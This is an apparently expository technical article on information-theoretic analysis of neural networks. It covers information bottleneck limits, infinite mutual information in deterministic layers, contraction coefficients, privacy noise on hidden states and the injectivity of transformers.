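The last term measures what the features reveal about the input to someone who already knows the target. The limit I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T) holds with equality only if this term is zero. According to Asoodeh and Calmon, this requires T to depend on X only through some quantity that one can compute exactly from the input alone and also from the target alone. In the three-bit example, the random flip leaves X and Y with no such quantity except a constant, so the frontier lies strictly below the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) except at zero.

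We can calculate this frontier exactly. Only X₁ matters for the target, and *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) shows that the best feature T for a pair of bits like X₁ and Y is a copy of X₁, flipped at random with some probability δ. Then I(X;T) = 1 − H(δ). T differs from Y with probability 0.1 + 0.8δ, so I(T;Y) = 1 − H(0.1 + 0.8δ). Mrs. Gerber's lemma implies that no other features do better, and *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* (2018) also uses it to find this frontier.

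| Bits about the input, I(X;T) | Limit on I(T;Y) from the inequality | True frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.811 | 0.531 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The AND of the first two bits carries 0.172 bits of information about the target, far less than the 0.46 bits that a noisy copy of X₁ equally informative about the input would carry.

The gap is similar for continuous quantities. If X and Y follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, then I(X;Y) ≈ 0.74 bits. The inequality allows features that hold 1 bit about X to hold up to 0.74 bits about Y, but Asoodeh and Calmon's formula for the frontier gives a maximum of only 0.47 bits.

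### When the input determines the target

In many classification problems, every input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that the information bottleneck frontier then coincides with the limits set by the data processing inequality. The frontier rises along the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) until both equal H(Y), then stays flat.

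Features that copy the correct label with probability α and are blank otherwise can reach any point on the rising part, with a suitable α. They hold αH(Y) bits about the target and the same amount about the input, because they reveal only the input's label.

Because of this shape, varying β in the bottleneck objective cannot single out an intermediate point on the rising part. There, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) have the same value r, so the objective equals (1 − β)r. When β is above 1, the best choice is the largest r, which means features equivalent to the label itself. When β is below 1, the best choice is to keep nothing, and at β = 1 all points on the rising part tie. Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest replacing I(X;T) with its square, which makes each point on the rising part optimal for a different value of β.

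A second problem is that reaching the frontier no longer shows that features are interesting. With 1,000 image classes, features could hold half the label information by grouping similar classes, such as border collies with golden retrievers. But a feature that copies the label half the time and outputs a blank otherwise reaches the same point on the information plane.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy layer of two units. With the ordinary objective, they found only three kinds of solution near the frontier: features with no compression, features with a tight cluster for each digit, and features collapsed into a single cluster. The features collapsed when β fell below about 2.2, whereas the theory predicts a threshold of 1. The researchers attributed the difference to practical details of the optimisation.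 The squared objective did produce intermediate solutions, but these grouped the digits arbitrarily. In one, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight shared a third. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently.

These problems persist in approximate form when the labels are nearly a function of the input. They also arise whenever one measures information on a training set with no repeated inputs, because each input then has only one label.

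In the deterministic case, if a network classifies every example correctly, all its layers hold the same amount of information about the label, though they can differ in how much they hold about the input. Fano's inequality with P = 0 gives H(Y|T) = 0 for the last layer, so that layer holds all H(Y) bits about the label, and by the data processing inequality every earlier layer does too. Such a network therefore cannot make the tradeoff that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested, in which deeper layers lose some information about the label in exchange for holding less about the input. They had shown this tradeoff on a task with noisy labels.

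## Why is a layer's information about its input often infinite or constant?

By the data processing inequality, a layer's information about its input, I(X;T), cannot increase with depth. In a deterministic network, which has no random noise, we often learn very little from this limit because I(X;T) is either infinite or the same finite number at every layer.

If the input is discrete, I(X;T) is simply the entropy of the features, H(T), as it was for the AND in the three-bit example.

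### Continuous inputs

A continuous quantity has infinite entropy. Suppose X is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Its first k binary digits can take 2ᵏ equally likely values, so they hold k bits, and k has no upper limit. A feature that copies X therefore holds infinitely many bits about it. So does X/1000, because multiplying by 1000 recovers X exactly.

Now let X consist of 100 independent numbers of this kind, and let the feature map keep only the first, T = X₁. This is a projection from 100 dimensions to one. If we cut each number off after k binary digits, the amounts are finite:

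| Binary digits per number | Bits in the input | Bits that T keeps | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| 32 | 3,200 | 32 | 3,168 |

The mutual information between continuous variables is the limit of such values as k grows, so I(X;X) and I(X;T) are both infinite. The map has discarded 99 dimensions, yet the inequality reduces to ∞ ≥ ∞. The exact equation for the loss doesn't help either, because it would require subtracting infinity from infinity.

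Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that I(X;T) is infinite for almost all weights in many deterministic networks. Weights picked at random from a continuous distribution therefore give infinite information with probability one. Setting all the weights to zero is an exception, because the features are then constant. The proof assumes that at least part of the input's distribution has a continuous density on a closed, bounded region. It also assumes that the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, either is smooth with a slope that is always positive, like tanh, or stretches and shrinks distances only by limited factors.

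The proof depends on counting dimensions. The information dimension of a variable is the number of bits that each further binary digit of precision adds, in the limit of many digits. It is 100 for X in the projection example and 1 for T. Multiplying by almost any weight matrix lowers the dimension only if the next layer has too few units to hold it, and the permitted activation functions leave it unchanged. For example, the last features of a network with 100 inputs followed by layers of 30, 5 and 20 units have a dimension of at least 5. Rounded to k binary digits, they hold roughly 5k bits or more. All of these bits come from the input, and their number grows without limit as k increases.

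The information bottleneck objective, I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), is then infinite for almost all weights too, so a training method has nothing to minimise.

The theorem does not cover the ReLU, a common activation function that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU units can map a range of inputs to one value, and if the features take only finitely many values, I(X;T) is finite. Amjad and Geiger illustrate this with a function built from two ReLU units that is flat except for a short rising ramp. Suppose X is uniformly distributed over the intervals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, and the ramp is 0.02 wide. If the ramp lies in the gap between the intervals, the output has only two values and I(X;T) is 1 bit. If the ramp starts at 0.39 instead, the 1.25% of inputs between 0.39 and 0.4 get continuously varying outputs, and I(X;T) is infinite.

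### Finite datasets

Researchers often avoid infinite values by treating a dataset as the whole population. X is then equally likely to be any of n distinct examples, so H(X) = log₂ n. Any feature map that keeps the examples distinct has I(X;T) = log₂ n, which is 15.87 bits for 60,000 images.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that networks with strictly increasing activation functions keep the examples distinct for almost all weights, even if later layers have fewer units. A single unit can give 60,000 images different activations if the values lie close enough together. Every layer of such a network therefore has log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.87 bits of information about the input, before and throughout training. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that this value depends only on the number of images, not on their content or the network's weights.

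I(X;T) changes only when two examples start or stop sharing the same features. Giving two of the 60,000 images the same features lowers it by 2/60,000, or about 0.00003 bits. Small weight changes that don't make examples start or stop sharing features leave both terms of the bottleneck objective unchanged. Amjad and Geiger therefore describe the objective as piecewise constant, which holds for any deterministic network with finitely many possible inputs, whatever its activation function. Networks usually learn by following the slope of their objective, which here is zero almost everywhere.

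The information about the target, I(T;Y), cannot exceed H(Y), so it is finite when there are finitely many classes. With ten equally common classes it is at most 3.32 bits, even if the input is continuous, so the inequality still sets a meaningful limit on prediction. But on a finite dataset, I(T;Y) can also be constant across layers. If each image has one label and features that no other image shares, every layer holds the full 3.32 bits, even in a network with random weights. I(T;Y) can also be infinite if the target is continuous, as when the target is the number X₁ that the projection keeps.

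### Relabelling the features

Amjad and Geiger's other result is that the bottleneck objective does not measure whether features are simple to use or robust to errors in the input, because one-to-one relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged. The relabelling need only be one-to-one on the values that can occur, and the result applies to discrete inputs, continuous inputs and finite datasets.

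A simplified version of their example shows the problem with simplicity. Suppose the input falls into one of four equally likely regions, A, B, C and D. Regions A and C belong to one class, and B and D to the other. Two networks assign these features:

| Network | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes separated | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Classes interleaved | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Both networks have 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the class, so the objective is 2 − β for both. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies every input correctly in the network that separates the classes, and does no better than chance in the one that interleaves them. Amjad and Geiger suggest computing the objective after applying a simple decision rule such as this threshold, which leaves 1 bit of information about the class for the separated features and 0 for the interleaved ones.

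The decision rule does not help with robustness. In the ramp example, if the class is the interval that X falls in, a ramp from 0.40 to 0.42 and one from 0.49 to 0.51 give the same output for every input that can occur, so the objective is the same too. But if a measurement error turns 0.39 into 0.43, only the first ramp gives the wrong class.

### Measuring the loss instead

For discrete inputs, the conditional entropy H(X|T) gives the number of bits about the input that the features have lost. Geiger (2014), in *Information Loss in Deterministic Systems*, uses it as the definition of information loss. The losses of successive layers add up:

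H(X|T₂) = H(X|T₁) + H(T₁|T₂).

This loss can be finite for continuous inputs too, even though I(X;T) is infinite. Squaring a number whose distribution is symmetric around zero removes its sign and nothing else, so it loses exactly 1 bit. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 and the map squares only the negative values, the loss is about 0.92 bits. Small outputs are more likely to come from negative inputs, so the output still carries some information about the sign.

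For the projection from 100 dimensions to one, H(X|T) is infinite. Geiger's relative information loss deals with such cases by taking a ratio before taking the limit:

relative loss = lim H(Xₖ|T) / H(Xₖ),

where Xₖ is the input cut off after k binary digits and k grows without limit. In the projection example, the ratio is 99/100 for every k, so the relative loss is 99%. In general, keeping M of N coordinates loses a share (N − M)/N, if the input has a joint density over all N dimensions.

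The measure also works for maps that treat some inputs differently from others. *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (Geiger and Kubin, 2013) gives the example of a centre clipper, an audio device that sets weak signals to zero and passes strong ones unchanged. The clipper both keeps and loses an infinite amount of information. Its relative loss is the probability that a signal falls in the clipped range, so a clipper that zeroes 30% of inputs has a relative loss of 30%.

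Relative information loss counts dimensions and ignores how the input is distributed over them. Suppose each of the 99 numbers that the projection discards equals the one it keeps plus a tiny independent error. The relative loss is still 99%, although T gives an excellent estimate of the whole input. If the errors are exactly zero, the input has only one dimension and the loss is zero. Keeping the coordinate with the largest variance also gives the same relative loss as keeping the one with the smallest. Rounding a continuous input to any finite number of digits loses 100%, because it keeps only finitely many of the input's infinitely many bits.

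There is also some doubt about how widely the dimension count applies. Geiger and Kubin state that for every map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, the share of information kept equals the dimension of T divided by the dimension of X. Geiger's later thesis proves this for projections but lists the general statement as a conjecture.

### Binning and noise

Binning divides the range of each activation into intervals and records only which interval it falls in. The binned features are discrete, so their information about the input is finite, but it depends on the width of the bins. In the four-region example, two bins of width 0.5 give 1 bit for both networks, while ten bins of width 0.1 give 2 bits, the true value. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, 2023) explains that on a dataset of n examples, sufficiently small bins always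 give log₂ n bits unless the network maps different examples to the same features. Wider bins mainly measure how closely the features cluster.

Binned information can also violate the inequality by increasing from one layer to the next, because the network passes on the exact activations, not the bins. If the next layer multiplies the features 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 by 4, all four results fall in different bins of width 0.5. The binned information then rises from 1 bit to 2, while the true value stays at 2. This affects claims that networks compress their inputs during training, because many of them rely on binned measurements.

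*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* avoids choosing a bin width.

This 2026 paper uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single linear formula within each. The region an input falls in is a discrete variable, so one can estimate its information about the target by counting examples. But a deep network can have so many regions that almost every example falls in a different one. The estimate then approaches the full entropy of the target, whether or not the network has learned anything. To avoid this, the paper merges regions with nearly the same formula, which requires choosing how similar the formulas must be.

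Adding random noise to the features can also make I(X;T) finite, because the noise hides small differences between them. I(X;T) then depends on the distances between features. Doubling every activation is invertible, so it doesn't change I(X;T) in a deterministic network, but it makes the features easier to distinguish when the noise stays the same size.

Adding noise doesn't always make the information finite. Adilova and colleagues prove that ordinary dropout leaves I(X;T) infinite under the conditions of Amjad and Geiger's theorem. Dropout sometimes drops no units, and the input can then be determined from the features as precisely as it could without dropout. Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a normally distributed random number, makes the information finite in ReLU networks if the inputs have a bounded range and a bounded density. By the data processing inequality,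 the information is then finite in all later layers too, provided no skip connection bypasses the noise.

In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) extend this result to smooth activation functions such as tanh. They also tested around 500 noisy models with eight architectures to see whether low information about the input means that features form tight clusters by class. Overall, models with tighter clusters tended to hold more information about the input, although the relationship reversed in some training setups. Strong noise can lower I(X;T) while leaving the features widely scattered, and tight clusters can still hold a lot of information if the noise is weak enough.

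## How much information must noise or finite precision remove?

I(X;T) can be infinite in a deterministic network only if the features have unlimited precision. Computers store each activation in a fixed number of bits. A layer of d units with b bits each can take at most 2^(db) different values, so

I(X;T) ≤ H(T) ≤ db bits.

For example, a layer of 100 units at 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades takes 6,272 bits to store without compression. If all such images were equally likely, the layer would have to lose at least 4,672 of those bits. Real images are far more predictable, so the minimum loss is much smaller and may be zero. By the data processing inequality, any later layer that depends only on this one can also hold at most 1,600 bits about the image, however wide it is.

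### Gaussian noise

Noise gives a similar limit. Suppose each unit outputs its computed value plus independent, normally distributed noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the computed value divided by the variance of the noise, averaged over the units. Then

I(X;T) ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio).

The proof uses differential entropy, h, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. For a single unit, I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), and once the input is known, only the noise is uncertain. Among all distributions with variance v, the normal distribution has the highest differential entropy, ½ log₂(2πev). If the signal has variance s and the noise has variance v, the information is therefore at most

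½ log₂(2πe(s + v)) − ½ log₂(2πev) = ½ log₂(1 + s/v).

Adding up d units gives the formula for the layer. Dependence between the units can only lower the total.

With 100 units and a ratio of 100, the limit is about 333 bits, or 3.3 bits per unit, about enough to distinguish ten levels. Halving the standard deviation of the noise raises the limit to about 432 bits, almost 1 bit more per unit. As the noise approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, consistent with the infinite values for noiseless layers.

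These formulas limit the total information a layer can hold, but they don't determine how much it loses about any particular target. A layer that can hold 333 bits may preserve a one-bit target almost perfectly. Guaranteeing that a layer loses some information about every target requires a stronger version of the data processing inequality.

### Contraction coefficients

Let U be any source of information about which the input X tells something, such as a target, and let U → X → T be a Markov chain. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, describe the contraction coefficient of the step from X to T as

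η = the largest possible value of I(U;T) / I(U;X),

taken over all sources U and all distributions of X. (Strictly it is a supremum, a value that the ratio may approach without reaching.) The strong data processing inequality is then

I(U;T) ≤ η I(U;X).

It improves on the ordinary inequality only if η is below 1.

For a bit that flips with probability δ, the coefficient is (1 − 2δ)². With δ = 0.1 this is 0.64, so the flip removes at least 36% of the information about any source. If the source is the bit itself and the bit is fair, the flip leaves 0.531 of 1 bit, well below the limit of 0.64. The flip removes a smaller share when the source is only weakly related to the bit. If a source U agrees with the bit 60% of the time, the bit holds 0.0290 bits about U before the flip and 0.0185 after it, so 63.8% survives.

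The square arises because the mutual information between two nearly independent bits is roughly quadratic in their correlation. If two fair bits agree with probability (1 + c)/2, where c is small, their mutual information is about c²/(2 ln 2) bits. Flipping one of the bits with probability δ multiplies c by 1 − 2δ, so it multiplies the information by about (1 − 2δ)².

Multiplying the contraction coefficients of the steps in a chain gives an upper bound on the fraction of information that survives. If a fair bit passes through five steps, each of which independently flips it with probability 0.1, each coefficient is (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64, so at most 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.107 bits survive. The exact amount is smaller. Each step multiplies the correlation with the original bit by 0.8, so the correlation falls from 1 to 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328. The final bit therefore differs from the original with probability (1 −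 0.328)/2 ≈ 0.336, and the surviving information is 1 − H(0.336) ≈ 0.079 bits, where H is the binary entropy.

| Steps | Bound (bits) | True value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.410 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.262 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

### Noisy neurons and the cost of redundancy

A network can slow this decay by keeping several copies of each bit. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, studied networks whose neurons output 0 or 1 and give the wrong output with probability δ. Analog hardware and biological neurons both have noise of this general kind. For a layer of d neurons with independent errors, they prove that

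η ≤ 1 − (4δ(1 − δ))^d.

With one neuron, the bound is again (1 − 2δ)². For an error probability of δ = 0.1, it is 0.64 with one neuron, 0.953 with three and 0.99996 with ten. A wide layer has room for many copies, so the guaranteed loss is close to zero.

A small network with three neurons per layer shows the effect. In the first layer, all three neurons copy the input bit, and in every later layer, each neuron outputs the majority vote of the previous three. At least two of the three neurons in a layer fail with probability 0.028, so the majority changes much less often than a single neuron does. A noise-free vote after the fifth layer holds about 0.46 bits about the input, compared with 0.079 bits for the chain of single neurons. Multiplying the coefficients gives an upper bound of 0.79 bits.

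Redundancy works less well if neurons fail together. Zhou and colleagues add a small chance that a whole layer flips at once, keep each neuron's overall error rate the same, and find that their upper bound on the surviving information falls.

They then work out how many neurons a reliable network needs. Suppose its output must be right with probability at least 1 − ε for every input. By Fano's inequality, the output must hold at least 1 − H(ε) bits about some input bit, so the product of the layers' coefficients must be at least that large. This sets a minimum number of neurons, which rises with the number of layers. But without noise, deeper networks can compute many functions with fewer neurons.

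Zhou and colleagues combine the two requirements for the parity function, which indicates whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. They take 500 million input bits, neurons that err 37% of the time, and an output that may be wrong 40% of the time. The network needs at least 126 neurons with three layers, because it is too shallow to compute parity with fewer, and at least 96 with five layers, because of the noise. The lowest minimum is 62, at four layers, whereas a noiseless network of up to six layers has a minimum of 7. These are lower bounds, so a working network might need many more neurons.

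The same calculation applies to a memory that stores one bit in many unreliable cells and corrects errors at regular intervals. If each cell flips with probability 0.1 per interval, each cell added to a large memory multiplies the upper limit on storage time by about 2.8. With majority voting, each added cell multiplies the actual storage time by at least 1.7. Both the limit and the actual time grow exponentially with the number of cells, so noise that strictly limits one cell can have little practical effect on a large group.

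### Dropout and Gaussian noise

If dropout sets each of d activations to zero with probability q, its coefficient is η = 1 − q^d (He, Yu and Goldfeld, 2024, *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*). This is the probability that at least one unit survives. If every unit reveals the source, the information is lost only when all of them drop out. At the common setting of q = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.999 for ten units, and for 100 units it differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²⁹.

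For Gaussian noise, the result depends on whether the activations have a hard maximum. Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, derive a bound for signals with such a maximum. Applied to d tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 1, it gives

η ≤ 1 − 2Q(√d),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The bound is 0.683 for one unit, 0.954 for four and 0.9999994 for 25. Information about any source then decays exponentially with the number of noisy layers, but in wide layers the guaranteed rate is tiny.

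If only the signal's average strength is limited, the coefficient is 1. A source can then send zero nearly all the time and, rarely, a huge positive or negative value. The average strength stays low, but the noise hardly ever hides the sign of the huge values. ReLU activations have no maximum, so limiting their average size does not guarantee a fixed rate of information loss.

Over many such steps, the surviving information still falls toward zero, but it can do so very slowly. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that after n steps it is at most on the order of (log log n)/(log n), and that suitable processing between the steps can achieve this rate. Going from a million steps to a trillion lowers that expression by only about 37%. The capacity formula requires only the average limit, so a layer can have both a strict limit of 333 bits and a contraction coefficient of 1.

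### Does depth alone make information contract?

Zhang and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*, used contraction to explain why deep networks often work well on new data. They bound the generalization error, which is the difference between a network's average loss on new data and its loss on the training data. For a network with L contracting layers, their upper bound on its expected value is

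η^(L/2) × √(2σ² I(D;W)/n),

where n is the number of training examples, I(D;W) is the information that the weights W hold about the training set D, and σ depends on the loss function. If η were 0.64, ten layers would multiply the bound by 0.107 and twenty layers by 0.012.

The argument depends on Zhang and colleagues' definition of a contraction layer as any layer that loses information. They rely on a theorem that, as they state it, puts a step's coefficient below 1 whenever the step's input cannot be perfectly recovered from its output. By this test, every pooling layer and every layer with fewer outputs than inputs contracts.

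The theorem is false in that form. In the three-bit example, a layer that keeps only the first two bits loses information, because nobody can recover the third bit from its output. But if the source U is the first bit, the input and the output each hold 1 bit of information about U, so the ratio is 1.

The same argument works for any deterministic layer whose output is not constant. If the source U is the features T themselves, the input and the features both hold H(T) bits about U, because the input determines the features, and the ratio is 1. If H(T) is infinite, U can instead record whether one feature exceeds a threshold that it passes only some of the time. Both amounts are then finite and equal.

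Polyanskiy and Wu's 2015 paper gives the correct condition for steps with finitely many possible inputs and outputs. The coefficient is below 1 only if every two inputs have at least one possible output in common, which rules out error-free communication. Random flips satisfy this condition, but a deterministic layer violates it if it gives any two inputs different features.

A layer can therefore lose a lot of information without being guaranteed to lose a minimum fraction for every source. A projection that discards 99 of 100 coordinates has a contraction coefficient of 1, because it preserves all the information about a source that depends only on the remaining coordinate. Rounding also has a coefficient of 1, even though it reduces an infinite amount of information to a finite one.

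Zhang and colleagues need the inequality for only one source, the weights of the output layer, which training fits to the data. For that source, the ratio at a given layer may well be below 1. But this has to be shown for each network, and it would still not imply exponential decay. If layer k keeps a fraction 1 − 1/(k + 1)² of the information, so that successive layers keep 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, every layer loses some, but the product of these fractions never falls below 1/2. Similarly, a layer that keeps the first two of three bits and sets the third to zero loses no more when applied fifty times than when applied once.

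*An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) makes the same exponential claim, on the grounds that the feature maps in hidden layers are often noisy. Real noise does allow a bound of this type. He and colleagues point out that the coefficients of deterministic layers are 1 and derive bounds for networks with dropout or other noise instead. For dropout, the bound depends on this sum for each training example (Xᵢ, Yᵢ):

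(1 − q₁^d₁)(1 − q₂^d₂)… × I(Xᵢ;W|Yᵢ) + I(Yᵢ;W).

Each layer with dropout multiplies the first term by a factor that depends on that layer's dropout probability and width. The second term has no such factors because the label does not pass through the noisy layers, so adding depth does not shrink it. The first term shrinks slowly at realistic widths. For example, ten layers of ten units, with half the units dropped on average, multiply it by 0.99.

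In a numerical example with a finite set of possible weights, He and colleagues found that deeper and narrower networks could have smaller bounds. The bound was smallest when a hidden layer had only one unit, which they attribute to their worst-case estimate of how much information the weights can hold. They leave open how widely the advantage of deep, narrow networks applies.

A weaker result holds for deterministic networks. It gives a bound on the generalization error for each layer, and these bounds never increase with depth. If all the layers are injective, the bounds are equal.

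A network with a small generalization error can still be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues note that a network fits its training data less well if its layers lose information about the target. In the extreme case, the last layer holds no information about the target, and the network does no better than guessing on both training and new data, so its generalization error is zero.

### Can noise hide a prompt?

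Companies that store or transmit a language model's activations may want to hide the prompts that produced them. Without noise, the last-token state usually identifies the prompt. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested whether Gaussian noise could prevent this while keeping the model useful.

The capacity formula suggests why this is hard. Picking one prompt out of 50,000 takes only 15.6 bits. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 768 activations in each state, so the limit is 384 bits at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Lowering the limit to 15.6 bits would require noise with about 35 times the variance of the signal.

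Bell added noise to the last-token state at one layer, and an attacker who knew the noise distribution tried to find the original prompt in a bank of 50,000 candidates. The experiment covered 32 model-layer combinations across five models, with noise of various shapes and strengths. Bell counted a setting as moderately useful if the noisy model's top choice for the next token matched the original model's at least half the time, and as moderately private if even the most successful attack found the right prompt at most half the time. None of the 1,536 settings met both conditions. There were still none when the usefulness threshold was lowered from 50% to 20% agreement, and at 10% only three settings qualified, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

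Adding noise to 128 directions in the state of Mistral 7B did not hide the prompt from an attacker who knew which directions were noisy. The directions were chosen to confuse the attacker while affecting the predictions little. An attacker who ranked candidates by ordinary distance found the right prompt only 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other noise that disrupted the predictions equally. But an attacker who ignored the noisy directions succeeded every time, because thousands of other directions had no added noise and were enough to identify the prompt.

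Adding noise in every direction avoids this weakness, but the noise must be weak in each direction. Bell proves that for a fixed disturbance to the predictions, there is some direction in which the squared difference between two states, relative to the noise, grows in proportion to the number of activations. Real prompts may not differ in that direction, so the theorem alone does not explain the experimental result, as Bell acknowledges.

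The experiment released only one state from one layer for each prompt of 32 or 64 tokens, not the full set of attention data that models store for a text. Releasing more states can reveal far more. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, a trained decoder given a single state never reconstructed a 32-token prompt exactly, while one given the states at all 32 positions reconstructed 94% of the prompts exactly. Adding equal noise in every direction reduced this to 22.6%. Adding more noise to the activations that affected the predictions less reduced it to zero, but in the main experiment, this type of noise also failed to combine moderate privacy with moderate usefulness.

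The results leave open whether other kinds of noise would do better. Bell also trained a new type of transformer that makes its predictions from a narrow part of each state, so that noise can cover the rest with less harm to the predictions. This model did reach moderate privacy and usefulness together, with usefulness measured against its own noiseless predictions. Even without noise, though, it predicted less well than ordinary transformers of the same size. In versions with 30 million to 1 billion parameters, its average loss was 1.7 to 3.1 bits per token higher.

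## Do language models lose any of the prompt?

Bell's attacker could usually identify a prompt from its noise-free last-token state. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for this. The paper studies decoder-only transformers, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. It proves that, with probability one over the random choice of initial weights, different prompts produce different last-token states in the final layer.

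The map from prompts to states is then injective, so I(X;T) = H(X), the most that the data processing inequality allows. The vectors at all positions in any one layer together determine the final last-token state, so they must also hold all the information in the prompt.

A transformer can keep prompts distinct even though several of its parts are not injective. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so adding 1 to every entry does not change the layer's output. But prompts produce only a finite list of vectors, and a layer can merge many vectors without merging any two on that list.

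### Why two prompts almost never collide

A toy model reads two tokens, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs the number w₁a + w₂b. The prompts 00, 01, 10 and 11 give the outputs 0, w₂, w₁ and w₁ + w₂. Two of these are equal only if w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0, w₁ = w₂ or w₁ = −w₂. These conditions describe four lines in the plane with axes w₁ and w₂. Lines have no area, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution fall on any of these with probability zero.

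The proof treats a transformer in the same way. Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state for the prompt s when the weights are θ. For two different prompts, s and s′, the squared distance between the states is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

and the prompts collide when h(θ) = 0.

A transformer combines additions, multiplications, exponentials, divisions by positive numbers and smooth activation functions. Each of these operations is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near any point. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so h is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a line in a plane has no area. It cannot be zero across a whole region and positive elsewhere, as a ReLU is.

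To show that h is not zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, and the resulting model need not be useful. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off the rest of the network, so that the last-token state is the token's embedding plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, they make one attention head copy the first token that differs into the last position. Since h is not zero everywhere, this pair collides only on a set of measure zero. The context window allows finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

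The proof must also show that training does not move the weights onto the collision set. A gradient step of size η takes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss. Such a step could send many different weights to the same point. For example, if a model had one weight w and a loss of w²/2, a step of size 1 would send every w to zero. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore examine the determinant of the step's Jacobian matrix, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks small volumes of weight space. The determinant is real-analytic, and they find a setting of the weights where it is not zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step cannot collapse a small region of weights to zero volume. A continuous distribution of weights therefore stays continuous after any finite number of steps, and the probability of a collision stays at zero. The argument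 also covers training on small batches of examples.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result from the final layer to each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts has the same last-position vector whatever the weights are, or almost all weights give every pair different vectors. The first case holds at the input embeddings, before any attention. There the vector depends only on the last token and its position, so prompts of equal length that end in the same token have the same vector.

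### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires:

- a finite vocabulary and a finite context window;
- real-analytic components, such as the GELU activation function, and layer normalisation with a small positive constant that prevents division by zero;
- initial weights from a continuous distribution, such as a normal one;
- a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1;
- exact arithmetic with real numbers.

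Weights set by hand can violate the conclusion. If two tokens have the same embedding, swapping one for the other doesn't change what the model computes. Von Strauss adds that the proof doesn't cover clipping weights or gradients, or training in low precision, because these operations can map a whole region of weights to a single value. Training runs commonly use both clipping and low precision, so the theorem describes an idealised version of them.

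The theorem also does not guarantee a minimum distance between states. In the toy model, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.5001 avoid all four lines, but the outputs for 10 and 01 differ by only 0.0001. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models keep prompts usefully far apart.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. For each model and layer they compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, and counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. They found none. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

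| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Von Strauss found that vectors in Llama and Qwen models grow with depth, while the distances stay roughly stable relative to the vectors' average length. The increase in distance therefore does not mean that later layers hold more information about the prompt.

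Random sampling is unlikely to find a rare collision, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched where one seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose last-token states were closest to other prompts' states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They again report no collisions, this time in more than 343 billion pairs per model. That count fits Gemma 3-1B, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. But GPT-2 Small, the other model in this test, has only about 50,000 tokens, so the same procedure would give about 13 billion pairs.

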